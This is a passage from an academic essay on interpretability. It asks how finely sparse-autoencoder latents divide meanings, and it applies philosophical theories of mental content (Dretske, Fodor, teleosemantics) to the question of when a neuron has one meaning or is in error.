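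Training produces such gaps because of the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" has to activate both on that word. Suppose the two latents' directions are perpendicular and each content has a strength of 1. Activating both latents at 1 adds 2 to the penalty. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same state with an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally accurate, so training favours the merged latent. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off on "short", or the reconstruction would include "starts with S" twice.

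Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data that contained four known contents. When the contents occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second content occurred only together with the first, the first latent switched off whenever the second content was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two. All of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested showed absorption, which was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

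Judged by its inputs, the main latent stands for "starts with S, except in 'short'". The exception comes from the SAE, since the language model still uses the "starts with S" component when it spells "short". The latent for "short" has two overlapping contents, like a unit that stands for both "dog" and "greyhound". *C²R* (2026) reports a training method that reduces both splitting and absorption by making an SAE select its latents more consistently across inputs. If training the SAE differently changes how finely its latents divide meanings while the language model stays the same, that division is at least partly a property of the SAE.

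### Six latents or nine

Merging can reduce the sparsity penalty even when neither content implies the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Both can copy the network's activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the larger SAE. If the network also represented three sizes, the choice would be between nine latents and 27. The longer list divides meanings more finely but adds no information, and it hides what blue squares and blue circles have in common.

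To find out how real SAEs change with size, Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction carried information the SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the similarity of decoder directions to predict which effect a latent would have.

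Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Larger SAEs therefore add new meanings as well as dividing old ones. But some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both a latent for blue and a latent for squares.

The researchers also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rewrote each direction as a sum of about four entries from a set of 2,304. The entries for an Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. To test these breakdowns, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's entries and asked it to pick that latent from five. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20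 per cent for guessing.

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents are not atomic, meaning that they can be divided further. The entries for Einstein look much like Hanks's components for "bank". But a single meaning can have several components, as "aunt" combines "female" with "sibling of a parent". The entries also accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions, and the rest may include much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists. The experiment is therefore better evidence that latents are not the smallest units of meaning than that each has several meanings.

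### Do separately trained SAEs agree?

If a network had one natural level of detail, we might expect SAEs of the same size to find it every time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

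Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30 per cent. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description doesn't mean that another training run would find the same content. Larger SAEs agreed less, and TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, agreed less than basic SAEs.

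Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Their criterion was looser, since they compared only decoder directions, and they used a different model and smaller SAEs.

Many of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

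The directions of individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues think the SAEs divide the same region in different ways. They reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true contents lay within a few dimensions. The SAEs recovered the region but not the individual contents. Disagreement between SAEs is therefore weak evidence that a network has no natural division, since the artificial data had one and the SAEs did not recover it.

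Agreement among SAEs isn't conclusive either, because they all have the same training objective. If that objective favours nine latents for the coloured shapes, every run might produce the same nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

### When to stop dividing

One rule for choosing how finely to divide meanings comes from data compression. Under the minimum description length principle, as described in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), the best model is the one that lets us describe the data completely in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to describe the model itself. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this principle to SAEs. Recording the 768 numbers in GPT-2's state directly, at seven bits each, takes 5,376 bits per token, while recording which of an SAE's latents are active, and how strongly, takes 1,405.

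A finer division saves bits because fewer latents are active at once, but each active latent takes more bits to specify. In the extreme case, an SAE has a separate latent for every possible text. Only one latent is active at a time, but its label has to contain as much information as the text itself, so this saves no bits.

We can apply the rule to the colours and shapes. Suppose that all nine combinations are equally common and that latents are simply on or off. With six latents, we have to specify one of three colours and one of three shapes. With nine, we have to specify one of nine combinations. The number of bits is the same:

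$$\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 = \log_2 9 \approx 3.17$$

The choice then depends on how much space the learned set takes to store. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) counts this space separately from the space needed to describe each input and to correct the remaining errors. Six directions take less space than nine, so the rule selects six. But if every square were blue, every circle red and every triangle green, three latents would be enough. The result therefore depends on which inputs we include and, in real networks, also on how much error we accept.

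Another rule is to stop splitting when it no longer improves the explanation, which is close to what the ICML paper on monosemanticity requires. A measure that Chanin and colleagues use to detect splits could make this rule precise. They train a simple classifier to predict whether a word starts with a given letter, first from the best single latent, then from the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. In one SAE, the second latent adds almost nothing for N but helps considerably for L, because one L latent responds to lowercase letters and the other to capitals.

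The threshold of 0.03 is a judgement based on examples like these. The measure also requires choosing what to predict. A researcher who wants to know which letter a word starts with can treat the two latents for L as one, but a researcher studying how the model uses capital letters has to keep them separate.

This suggests that the researcher's purpose should guide how finely we divide meanings, though it can only help us choose among divisions that the network itself supports. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, much as Kilgarriff thinks dictionary writers should choose senses to suit their readers. But usefulness alone isn't enough. A shop that sells only cat food and car parts might find "cat or front of a car" a useful category for sorting photographs, and this would not give the cat-and-car neuron a single meaning.

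### One true decomposition or several

Many researchers have hoped that each network has one correct division into features. If they could list all of a model's features, they might be able to check that none was dangerous. Paulo and Belrose observe that this plan seems to assume that a unique, objective division exists and that SAEs can find it.

Williams and colleagues challenge that assumption with examples from other sciences. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these is the correct level. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a brain cell as a single step in one explanation and break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models suited to different aims. They think that feature splitting need not be a defect, and that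 researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

Pluralism suits ordinary splitting well, since letters and digits are parts of base64 text just as cells are parts of organisms. It is less able to justify absorption. "Starts with S, except in 'short'" is a bad description of how the model spells, rather than a broader or narrower version of "starts with S". A pluralist can reject it because it leads to a false prediction about "short".

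A network might still have a single best decomposition that SAEs fail to find. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether one exists. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition". They explain that when directions overlap heavily, different combinations can produce the same activations. They also describe recent work that trains a language model together with its SAE and keeps the directions perpendicular, which gives each activation a unique decomposition. The number of good decompositions may therefore vary between networks, and developers may be able to reduce it.

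To say that a neuron has one meaning at a stated grain, a researcher first has to decide which differences between contents count, on which inputs, and how much error to allow. Whether the neuron meets that standard is then a fact about the network, and the researcher can be wrong about it. The word "tall" works in a similar way. A man is tall only by some standard of comparison, but once we compare him with jockeys, the answer depends on his height. With an SAE latent, the researcher also has to show that the network uses the latent's direction, because otherwise the claim may be true only of one SAE.

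The network also limits how finely we should divide meanings. A description is too fine if it separates contents that leave the network in the same state, as A and B do in the one-neuron language model, and too coarse if it joins contents that later layers use differently. Between these limits we can choose, although experiments may narrow the choice. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, six contents (three colors and three shapes) match the network's computation, and a latent for blue squares combines two of them. If later layers respond only to particular combinations of color and shape, nine is the better count.

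## What a feature carries information about, and the problem of error

Even after choosing a grain, we still have to decide which of a unit's activations are mistakes. For example, the Space Shuttle latent responded weakly to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. The latent may still have one meaning if that response was a mistake, but if it was correct, the latent stands for something besides shuttles.

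Philosophers of mind face the same question about thoughts, because an account of what thoughts are about must allow for false thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. The thought is about dogs, although a fox caused it. Informational theories try to explain what a state is about by its statistical connection with things in the world. They are a natural choice for neural networks, since researchers can count how often a unit is active on each kind of input.

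### Information as certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises an influential theory of this kind from a 1981 book. A signal $r$ carries the information that something, $s$, has the property $F$ if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading rules out an empty tank.

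Dretske argues that a probability threshold below 1, such as 0.9, would cause three problems. First, a signal could carry the information that a picture shows a cat and the information that it shows a sofa, but not that it shows both, because the probability of both may be below 0.9. Second, information would get lost along a chain of good copies. If C makes B 91 per cent likely and B makes A 91 per cent likely, C may make A less than 90 per cent likely. Third, information would no longer be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones doesn't know, before looking, that it is red, even though the probability is 94 per cent.

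In *Probability and information*, Suppes considers the demand for certainty a mistake. One worry is that nothing would meet it, since something can always go wrong, such as a spring breaking in a gauge. Dretske replies that we calculate such probabilities while holding some conditions fixed, much as we call a refrigerator empty without counting the dust in it. He accepts that the choice of conditions is partly practical. For a neural network, the choice of dataset has a similar effect. A unit's activity might guarantee that an image shows a cat if the dataset contains only pets, but not if it also contains wildlife.

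Carrying information is not the same as having a meaning. A signal can carry the information that an image shows a cat only if the image shows one, so information cannot be false. A signal also carries many pieces of information at once, because whatever makes it certain that an image shows a greyhound also makes it certain that the image shows a dog and an animal.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give examples of both limits. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about edges in the image, object boundaries and texture details, and its statistics don't single out one of these. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will reach for things in the wrong place, apparently because their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their visual system carries exactly as much information about location as anyone else's.

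### A unit that fires on cats and car fronts

An invented example shows what the condition implies for a network. Of 10,000 images, 500 show cats, 500 show the fronts of cars and 9,000 show neither. A unit in the network counts as firing when its activation exceeds some fixed level. It fires on 450 of the cats, 400 of the car fronts and 90 of the other images, or 940 in all.

By Dretske's condition, the firing carries only the information that the image shows a cat, a car front or one of the 90 other things. It doesn't carry the information that the image shows a cat, or even that it shows a cat or a car front, because it makes neither certain. The full list is no more informative than "whatever activates the unit", and if that counted as one meaning, every unit would be monosemantic.

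Later theories drop the demand for certainty and pick the property on which the state depends most. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, set out several ways to measure this dependence, and these give different answers for the invented unit:

| Candidate content | Its chance, given firing | Rise in its chance when the unit fires | Correlation with firing | Chance of firing, given the content |
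|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.63 | **0.90** |
| Car front | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Cat or car front | **0.90** | **0.80** | **0.86** | 0.85 |

Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for the chance that a content is present when the unit fires. Choosing contents by specificity creates a bias toward longer lists, because adding an alternative with "or" can never lower that chance, and raises it if the unit ever fires on the added alternative alone. "Cat or car front" therefore always scores higher than "cat", and a longer list would score higher still.

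The chance that the feature fires given the content has no such bias. The figure for "cat or car front" is an average of the figures for cats and car fronts, so it can't be higher than the higher of the two. The philosopher Robert Rupert uses this measure in a theory of how mental symbols refer to kinds of things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symbol occurs on four of six encounters with one kind, all three encounters with a second and one of four encounters with a third. On Rupert's theory, the symbol refers to the second kind, although the first produced it more often.

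This measure has the opposite fault, because it favours narrow contents. If the unit fired on 49 of 50 Siamese cats, "Siamese cat" would score higher than "cat". The measure also selects only one content unless there is a tie, so a rule of this form can hardly ever assign a unit two meanings. If the unit had fired on 460 of the car fronts instead of 400, its content would have changed from "cat" to "car front", and all 450 firings on cats would have become errors.

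### The disjunction problem

Suppose another unit fires on 450 of the 500 cats, 90 foxes and nothing else. When it fires, the image certainly shows a cat or a fox, but the chance of a cat is only 450/540, or 0.83. The firing therefore meets Dretske's strict condition for "cat or fox" and fails it for "cat", even though it seems natural to say that the unit means "cat" and sometimes fires in error.

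Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, turned cases like this into a general objection. It is known as the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction. Applied to the unit, it goes as follows:

1. The content of a state is the property with which it correlates best.
2. The unit correlates better with "cat or fox" than with "cat", since foxes cause some of its firings.
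3. The unit therefore means "cat or fox".
4. A fox is a cat or a fox, so firing on a fox is correct.
5. The same reasoning applies to anything else that makes the unit fire.
6. No firing is therefore ever a mistake.

If states can misrepresent, at least one premise is false. Roche and Sober point out that the second premise is guaranteed to be true only if "correlates better" refers to the probability of the content given that the unit fires. Under the statistical definition of correlation, which content correlates better depends on how many foxes are in the dataset. If there are 100 foxes, the unit's correlation is 0.86 with "cat" and 0.95 with "cat or fox". If there are 300, the correlation with "cat" is still 0.86, but the correlation with "cat or fox" is only 0.81.

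This difference fits the common-sense judgement that firing on 90 foxes out of 100 looks like part of the unit's meaning, while firing on 90 out of 300 looks more like an occasional mistake. But the rate is only evidence of what the unit means. A unit could mean "cat or fox" and be bad at detecting foxes, just as some of the latents that Tian and colleagues tested stayed off on many texts that seemed to fit them. Conversely, a unit that means "cat" could wrongly fire on nearly every fox.

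### Three readings of one firing pattern

There are at least three ways to read the unit's record on cats and foxes:

| What the unit means | Firings on cats | Firings on foxes |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 450 correct | 90 mistakes |
| "Cat or fox", as one content | 450 correct | 90 correct |
| "Cat" and, as a separate content, "fox" | 450 correct | 90 correct |

The counts are the same on every reading, so a rule that uses only the counts must give the same answer whichever reading is true.

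An example with words shows that the difference is real. Imagine three people who each say "gat" on seeing the same 450 cats and the same 90 foxes. The first speaks a language in which "gat" means "cat", but has poor eyesight and mistakes the foxes for cats. The second speaks a language with one general word for both animals, just as "aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. The third speaks a language in which the words for "cat" and "fox" happen to sound the same, as the words for a river bank and a savings bank do in English. We could not tell which person was which from a list of what they said in front of each animal, however long the list.

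An account of error would identify the person with poor eyesight, but it would not tell the other two apart, because neither makes mistakes. It therefore doesn't settle whether a unit is polysemantic or has one disjunctive content, a question that philosophers discussing the disjunction problem have seldom needed to ask.

Researchers do choose between the readings in practice. Nobody suggests that the cat-and-car neuron means "cat" and keeps mistaking cars for cats, although that reading is consistent with the counts. Presumably this is because cars look nothing like cats, so it is hard to see how such a mistake would arise. That reasoning relies on a belief about similarity or the network's mechanism, which doesn't come from the counts.

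Some activations don't fit any of these readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone asked "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can think of dogs without mistaking the question for a dog. A latent in a language model might likewise activate on this question because "dog" is a likely answer, and it would be wrong to count that as a mistake or a second meaning.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the disjunction problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models trained on different data come to arrange their inputs in similar ways because they are all approaching one underlying reality. The evidence comes from measuring which inputs each model treats as similar. Landau and Keren object that two models can agree about which inputs are similar even if there is not yet a fact about whether a given state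 represents one thing or another, or about which cases are errors.

### Cats or cat-like patterns

To test whether a better statistic could still give the right contents, Roche and Sober added a second requirement. A theory should allow us to conclude that a state represents a dog, and not the pattern of light on the retina through which the dog causes the state. They call this the distality problem, since the dog is the more distant cause. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, notes that a "dog" state has causes nearer to it than the dog, such as the light that reaches the eye, and causes further back, such as the dog's ancestors.

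The measure that handled "or" well fails here. Suppose that 90 per cent of cat images contain a certain pattern of ears and whiskers, and that the unit fires on 99 per cent of images with the pattern and 9 per cent of images without it. If cats affect the unit only through the pattern, the chance of firing given a cat is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.90$$

This is an average of 0.99 and 0.09, so it must be lower than 0.99, the chance of firing given the pattern. Under the rule, the feature would therefore mean the pattern rather than the cat. Firing on a fox with the right ears and whiskers would then no longer count as an error, because the fox has the pattern.

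Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 combinations of them, and none could solve both problems. They found one unusual measure, based on squared probabilities, that solves both in their simplest form, but it fails when both alternatives make firing more likely, as cats and foxes do. They don't conclude that every purely statistical theory must fail, but anyone who proposes to read contents off firing rates now has to show that their theory solves both problems.

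### Banning artificial contents

A simple response is to forbid contents like "cat or car front" because they combine unrelated things. Rupert's theory does this by applying only to natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances, which exist regardless of which categories people find useful. Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that Rupert needs this restriction to deal with the disjunction problem, given the theory's other assumptions.

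To apply the ban to a network, a researcher would write a list of permitted contents before looking at the unit, collect examples of each, and measure the share on which the unit fires. The result would depend on the list. A list limited to natural kinds would be too restrictive, because it would exclude Python code, academic citations and base64, which are among the clearest contents researchers have found in language models.

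Even if the list allowed more meanings, we still couldn't use it to distinguish mistakes from second meanings. With "cat or car front" off the list, the cat-and-car unit might have two meanings, or it might mean "cat" and make 400 mistakes on cars. Leaving "cat or car front" off the list could also rule out the right answer. Suppose the shop that sells only cat food and car parts trains a network to give a single label to pictures of cats and pictures of car fronts. The network might well develop a unit whose content is "cat or car front", since it only has to distinguish those pictures from all others.

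### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, relies on what would happen if the connections between a state and its causes were different. The idea is that foxes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing them, foxes would stop too, but if people learned to recognise foxes, dogs would go on causing "dog" thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory as three conditions. A state means X if:

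1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. For anything else that causes the state, that connection depends on the connection with Xs, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

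In a network, a researcher could break the connection between cats and a unit's firing, or between foxes and its firing, and check whether the other survives. Suppose that a unit adds the activations of an ear detector and a whisker detector and fires if the sum exceeds 1.5. A typical cat scores 1 on each, for a sum of 2, and a fox scores 1 and 0.6, for a sum of 1.6. Raising the threshold to 1.8 stops the unit from firing on foxes but not on cats, and raising it to 2.1 stops both. Any threshold low enough for the unit to fire on foxes also lets it fire on cats, so the fox connection seems to depend on the cat connection. On Fodor's theory, the unit would then mean "cat", and firing on a fox would be an error.

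This also answers a common objection to the theory. Critics ask why foxes would cause a state only because dogs do, unless the state already means "dog", which would make the theory circular. In the invented network, the reason is that both animals activate the same two detectors, and we can establish this without knowing what the unit means.

However, the result depends on how the researcher breaks the connection. Suppose cats also activate a detector for round faces and foxes don't. Giving the unit a weight of −1 from that detector lowers the sum for cats to 1 and leaves the sum for foxes at 1.6, so the unit now fires only on foxes. The asymmetry has disappeared, and the theory would need a rule for deciding which network changes count.

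Another drawback of changing the threshold is that it always makes the strongest activations look basic. Raising the threshold for the news latent that responded most to nuclear weapons would remove other international conflicts first, so they would seem to be errors even if the latent has a single general meaning.

Other objections carry over from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that electrodes in the brain could produce a state even if dogs did not, which would violate the second condition. Interpretability researchers do much the same whenever they set a unit's activation by hand, so they would have to limit the theory to activations caused by ordinary inputs. The distality problem also returns, because the connection with dogs may depend on the connection with some pattern on the retina.

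For the cat-and-car neuron, the test would probably show that the responses to cats and to car fronts do not depend on each other. Cutting the inputs for whiskers and eyes should leave the response to car fronts intact, and cutting the inputs for wheels and windows should leave the response to cats intact. That would be good evidence that the responses to cars are not errors, but it would not show whether the neuron has two contents or the single content "cat or car front", because the two responses could be independent in either case.

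### What happened during learning

Dretske answers the problem of error by looking at how a state acquired its connections. A child learns what a bird is by seeing birds and other things and being corrected, and so develops an internal state that carries the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still means "bird", and the child has made a mistake. Similarly, a patch of blue ink on a map means water even if the map-maker put it in the wrong place.

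Fodor objects that no moment separates learning a word from using it, and that the account doesn't cover states that nobody learned. The main objection is that if an aeroplane had flown past in the last lesson, the child would have said "bird" then too. The lessons therefore seem to have connected the state with "bird or aeroplane", which is the disjunction problem again. Adding that the teacher would have corrected the child makes the state's meaning depend on what the teacher intended, but the theory was supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's thoughts.

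Neural networks avoid some of these difficulties. Training usually stops at a definite step, and the weights then stay fixed unless developers resume it. A researcher with access to the training data can count how often the unit fired on each kind of image at the end of training. But training data rarely consist of chosen clear cases. If the unit was already firing on foxes, its content under Dretske's condition is "cat or fox". If the data contained no foxes, Fodor's question about the aeroplane applies, and the researcher can answer it by showing foxes to the network as it was at the end of training.

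A researcher can also measure correction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss $L$, so the researcher can calculate $\partial L / \partial a$, the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's activation $a$, on each image of a fox. If this derivative is positive, a slightly lower activation would have reduced the loss, and training was pushing the unit towards staying off. The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, although people did choose the labels.

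The loss, though, measures errors in the network's output rather than in the unit. A unit that mainly serves to identify cats might reduce the loss by firing on a fox, because this helps to rule out cars. In a language model, training corrects only the prediction of the next word, and there are no labels for whether a latent should have been active. To call a firing a mistake, we would have to know what function training developed the unit to perform.

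## What a feature has the function of representing

An organ can fail to perform its function. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, even when it pumps very little. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, uses this fact to explain how an internal state can be wrong. On these theories, a state means whatever it has the function of indicating, or of guiding behaviour towards, and it is wrong when it occurs without that thing.

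Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the usual definition of a trait's function as the effect that explains why natural selection favoured the trait in the recent past. Salivary glands have the function of secreting saliva because doing so benefited the animals that had them. A trait may rarely perform its function, as Shea (2018) illustrates in *Representation in Cognitive Science* with sperm, which rarely fertilise an egg. A state could therefore mean "cat" even if most of its occurrences were errors, which no theory based only on firing rates could easily allow.

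### Three accounts of the frog

Philosophers often test these theories with the example of a frog. Some cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small, dark and moving passes by, and the frog then snaps at it. In a pond the thing is usually a fly, but a frog in a laboratory will also snap at a plastic pellet. The cells misrepresent the pellet if they mean "food", but represent it correctly if they mean "small, dark, moving thing".

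On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state means depends on the systems that use it, which Millikan calls its consumers. Shea explains that the content is the condition that made the consumers' behaviour succeed in the past, when natural selection was favouring that behaviour. The consumers of a honeybee's dance are the other bees in the hive, which respond by flying off to look for nectar. If two seconds of waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun, the dance means that there is nectar at that spot, because such flights helped earlier colonies survive when nectar was there. *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to monkeys that run into trees on hearing one alarm call, look up on hearing another and look down on a third. These responses protect them from leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so those are the contents of the calls. The frog's tongue and stomach needed food, and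 a dark speck without food did nothing for them, so on Millikan's theory the frog's cells mean "food" and the pellet causes an error.

Karen Neander looks instead at what a state has the function of responding to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes her view of toads, which hunt in much the same way. Natural selection favoured cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, because toads with such cells caught more flies. The cells therefore mean "small, dark, moving thing", and firing at a pellet is correct. An error would require a fault in the animal, such as a damaged cell that fires at a large pale leaf. This view fits the abilities of an eye, which can detect size, shade and movement but not nutrition.

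Shea holds that learning, like evolution, can create functions. Millikan also thinks learned states have functions, which she derives partly from the evolved function of the learning mechanism. On her view, if a baby's brain evolved to track familiar people by their faces, the pattern it learns from the father's face has the function of tracking the father. Shea objects that many kinds of learning are too general for this. Someone who learns the song of a loon, a water bird, might be tracking loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound, and an evolved function of finding patterns doesn't determine which. Shea therefore looks at the behaviour an animal has come to repeat because of feedback, and at what explains that behaviour's success. If an animal learns to reach right when a light comes on, because there is a peanut on that side, it acquires a state about the peanut even if its ancestors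 never saw such a light.

Shea's approach, like Millikan's, seems to favour "food" in the frog's case. The link between the cells and dark specks explains how the frog gets fed only because the specks are usually food.

### Training as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does for a neural network what natural selection does for animals. Training keeps changes to the weights that lower the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights directly towards a lower loss, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter because both processes give us a standard of success.

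Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank whose neural network gives each applicant a credit score. The developers trained it to match scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same starting program might have learned to predict people's politics instead. The training history therefore helps explain why an output of 550 is about credit.

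Networks also avoid a difficulty with Millikan's theory. Shea doubts that we can identify consumers in a brain, because its circuits run forwards, backwards and sideways. In an image classifier such as InceptionV1, a unit's consumers are the later neurons its outgoing weights connect to.

The theories differ about networks in the same way as about frogs. Suppose a unit responds to a certain pattern of ears and whiskers, and its firing lowered the loss by making the label "cat" more likely. For Neander, the unit would mean the pattern, while for Millikan and Shea it would mean "cat", because making that label more likely lowered the loss only when the picture showed a cat. If the unit fires on a fox with that pattern of ears and whiskers, the firing is correct only under Neander's theory.

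### Counting the gains

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that teleosemantics requires both the right selection history and the right downstream use. We can use both requirements to count a feature's meanings.

The weights feeding the cat-and-car neuron make it respond to whiskers and to wheels. Training may have kept them because responding to whiskers improved the labels for cats and responding to wheels improved the labels for cars, which are two separate gains. Or there may have been a single gain, as in the shop that sells only cat food and car parts, where one label covers both kinds of picture. The following count distinguishes these two cases precisely. It is a proposal based on the theories above, not an established method.

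1. Sort the training inputs that activate the unit into kinds, at a stated grain. Keep only the kinds on which its firing lowered the loss.
2. Put two kinds in the same group if the same incoming weights produce the gain on both.
3. Also put two kinds in the same group if the unit's firing changes the network's output in the same way on both.
4. The number of groups is the number of meanings.

For step 2, the gain from incoming weight $w_i$ on inputs of kind $K$ is

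$$g_i(K) = \text{average over } x \text{ in } K \text{ of } \big[L(x \text{ with } w_i = 0) - L(x)\big]$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss on input $x$. Two kinds share incoming weights if the weights with large gains on one also have large gains on the other. This step follows Neander in asking what training selected the unit to respond to, while step 3 follows Millikan in asking what later layers needed from it.

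We can apply the count to the invented neuron $u$ from the swap test, which raises the cat score when another cat neuron is active and the car score when another car neuron is active. It has one incoming weight from a whisker detector and one from a wheel detector. The network has a third label, "neither", with a fixed score of 0, and turns scores into probabilities by taking $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. On a cat picture the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the probability of "cat" is $e/(e+2)$, or 0.58, and the loss is −ln 0.58, or 0.55. Without the whisker weight, all three scores are 0 and the loss is ln 3, or 1.10. The shop's network has only the labels "stock" and "other", and $u$ alone sets the score for "stock".

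| Network and picture | Gain from whisker weight | Gain from wheel weight | Effect of firing on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cat | 0.55 | 0 | "Cat" rises from 0.33 to 0.58 |
| Original, car | 0 | 0.55 | "Car" rises from 0.33 to 0.58 |
| Shop, cat | 0.38 | 0 | "Stock" rises from 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Shop, car | 0 | 0.38 | "Stock" rises from 0.50 to 0.73 |

In the original network, cats and cars share neither weights nor effects, so $u$ has two meanings. In the shop's network, they share an effect, so $u$ has the single meaning "cat or car".

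By this count, InceptionV1's dog-head neuron should also have one meaning. It responds to left-facing and right-facing heads through different weights, but both should affect the labels in the same way. Beagles and greyhounds affect different labels, but the neuron probably responds to both through the same weights, from detectors for snouts and fur. The neuron in the one-neuron language model also has one meaning, as it did on the causal notion, because its firing has the same effect on the output for A as for B.

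The count can also distinguish between the three readings of the unit that fires on cats and foxes. If firing on foxes raised the loss, those firings are mistakes. If it lowered the loss and foxes belong in the same group as cats, the unit has one content that covers both. If it lowered the loss and foxes form their own group, the unit has two contents.

Sharing weights or effects is a matter of degree, so the count needs a threshold. Such sharing can also create chains like Cruse's from blondes to marshmallows. If kind A shares weights with kind B, and B shares an effect with kind C, all three end up in one group even if A and C have nothing in common.

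### An experiment on the cat-and-car neuron

To apply the count to unit 55, a researcher would collect the ImageNet training photographs that activate it and sort them by what they show. The researcher would next set each incoming weight to zero in turn and record the loss. They would then switch off the unit and record how the label probabilities change.

These measurements show what the weights contribute at the end of training, which is good but not conclusive evidence of why training kept them. A more direct test is to resume training with one of these contributions removed. On every picture of a cat, the researcher would pass the next layer a fixed resting value instead of the unit's real activation, so that firing on cats could no longer affect the loss. Training would also need weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that weights would shrink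 away unless they continued to lower the loss.

If unit 55 has two separate gains, blocking the gain on cats should make its response to cats fade while its response to cars stays, and blocking the gain on cars should do the reverse. For comparison, blocking the dog-head neuron's gain on beagles should leave its response to beagles largely intact, because the gain on greyhounds would preserve the same weights. A second run with nothing blocked would show how much the responses drift anyway. This test checks whether kinds share incoming weights, but the earlier measurements are still needed to determine whether they share an effect on the output.

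### Does the frog's cell have a definite content?

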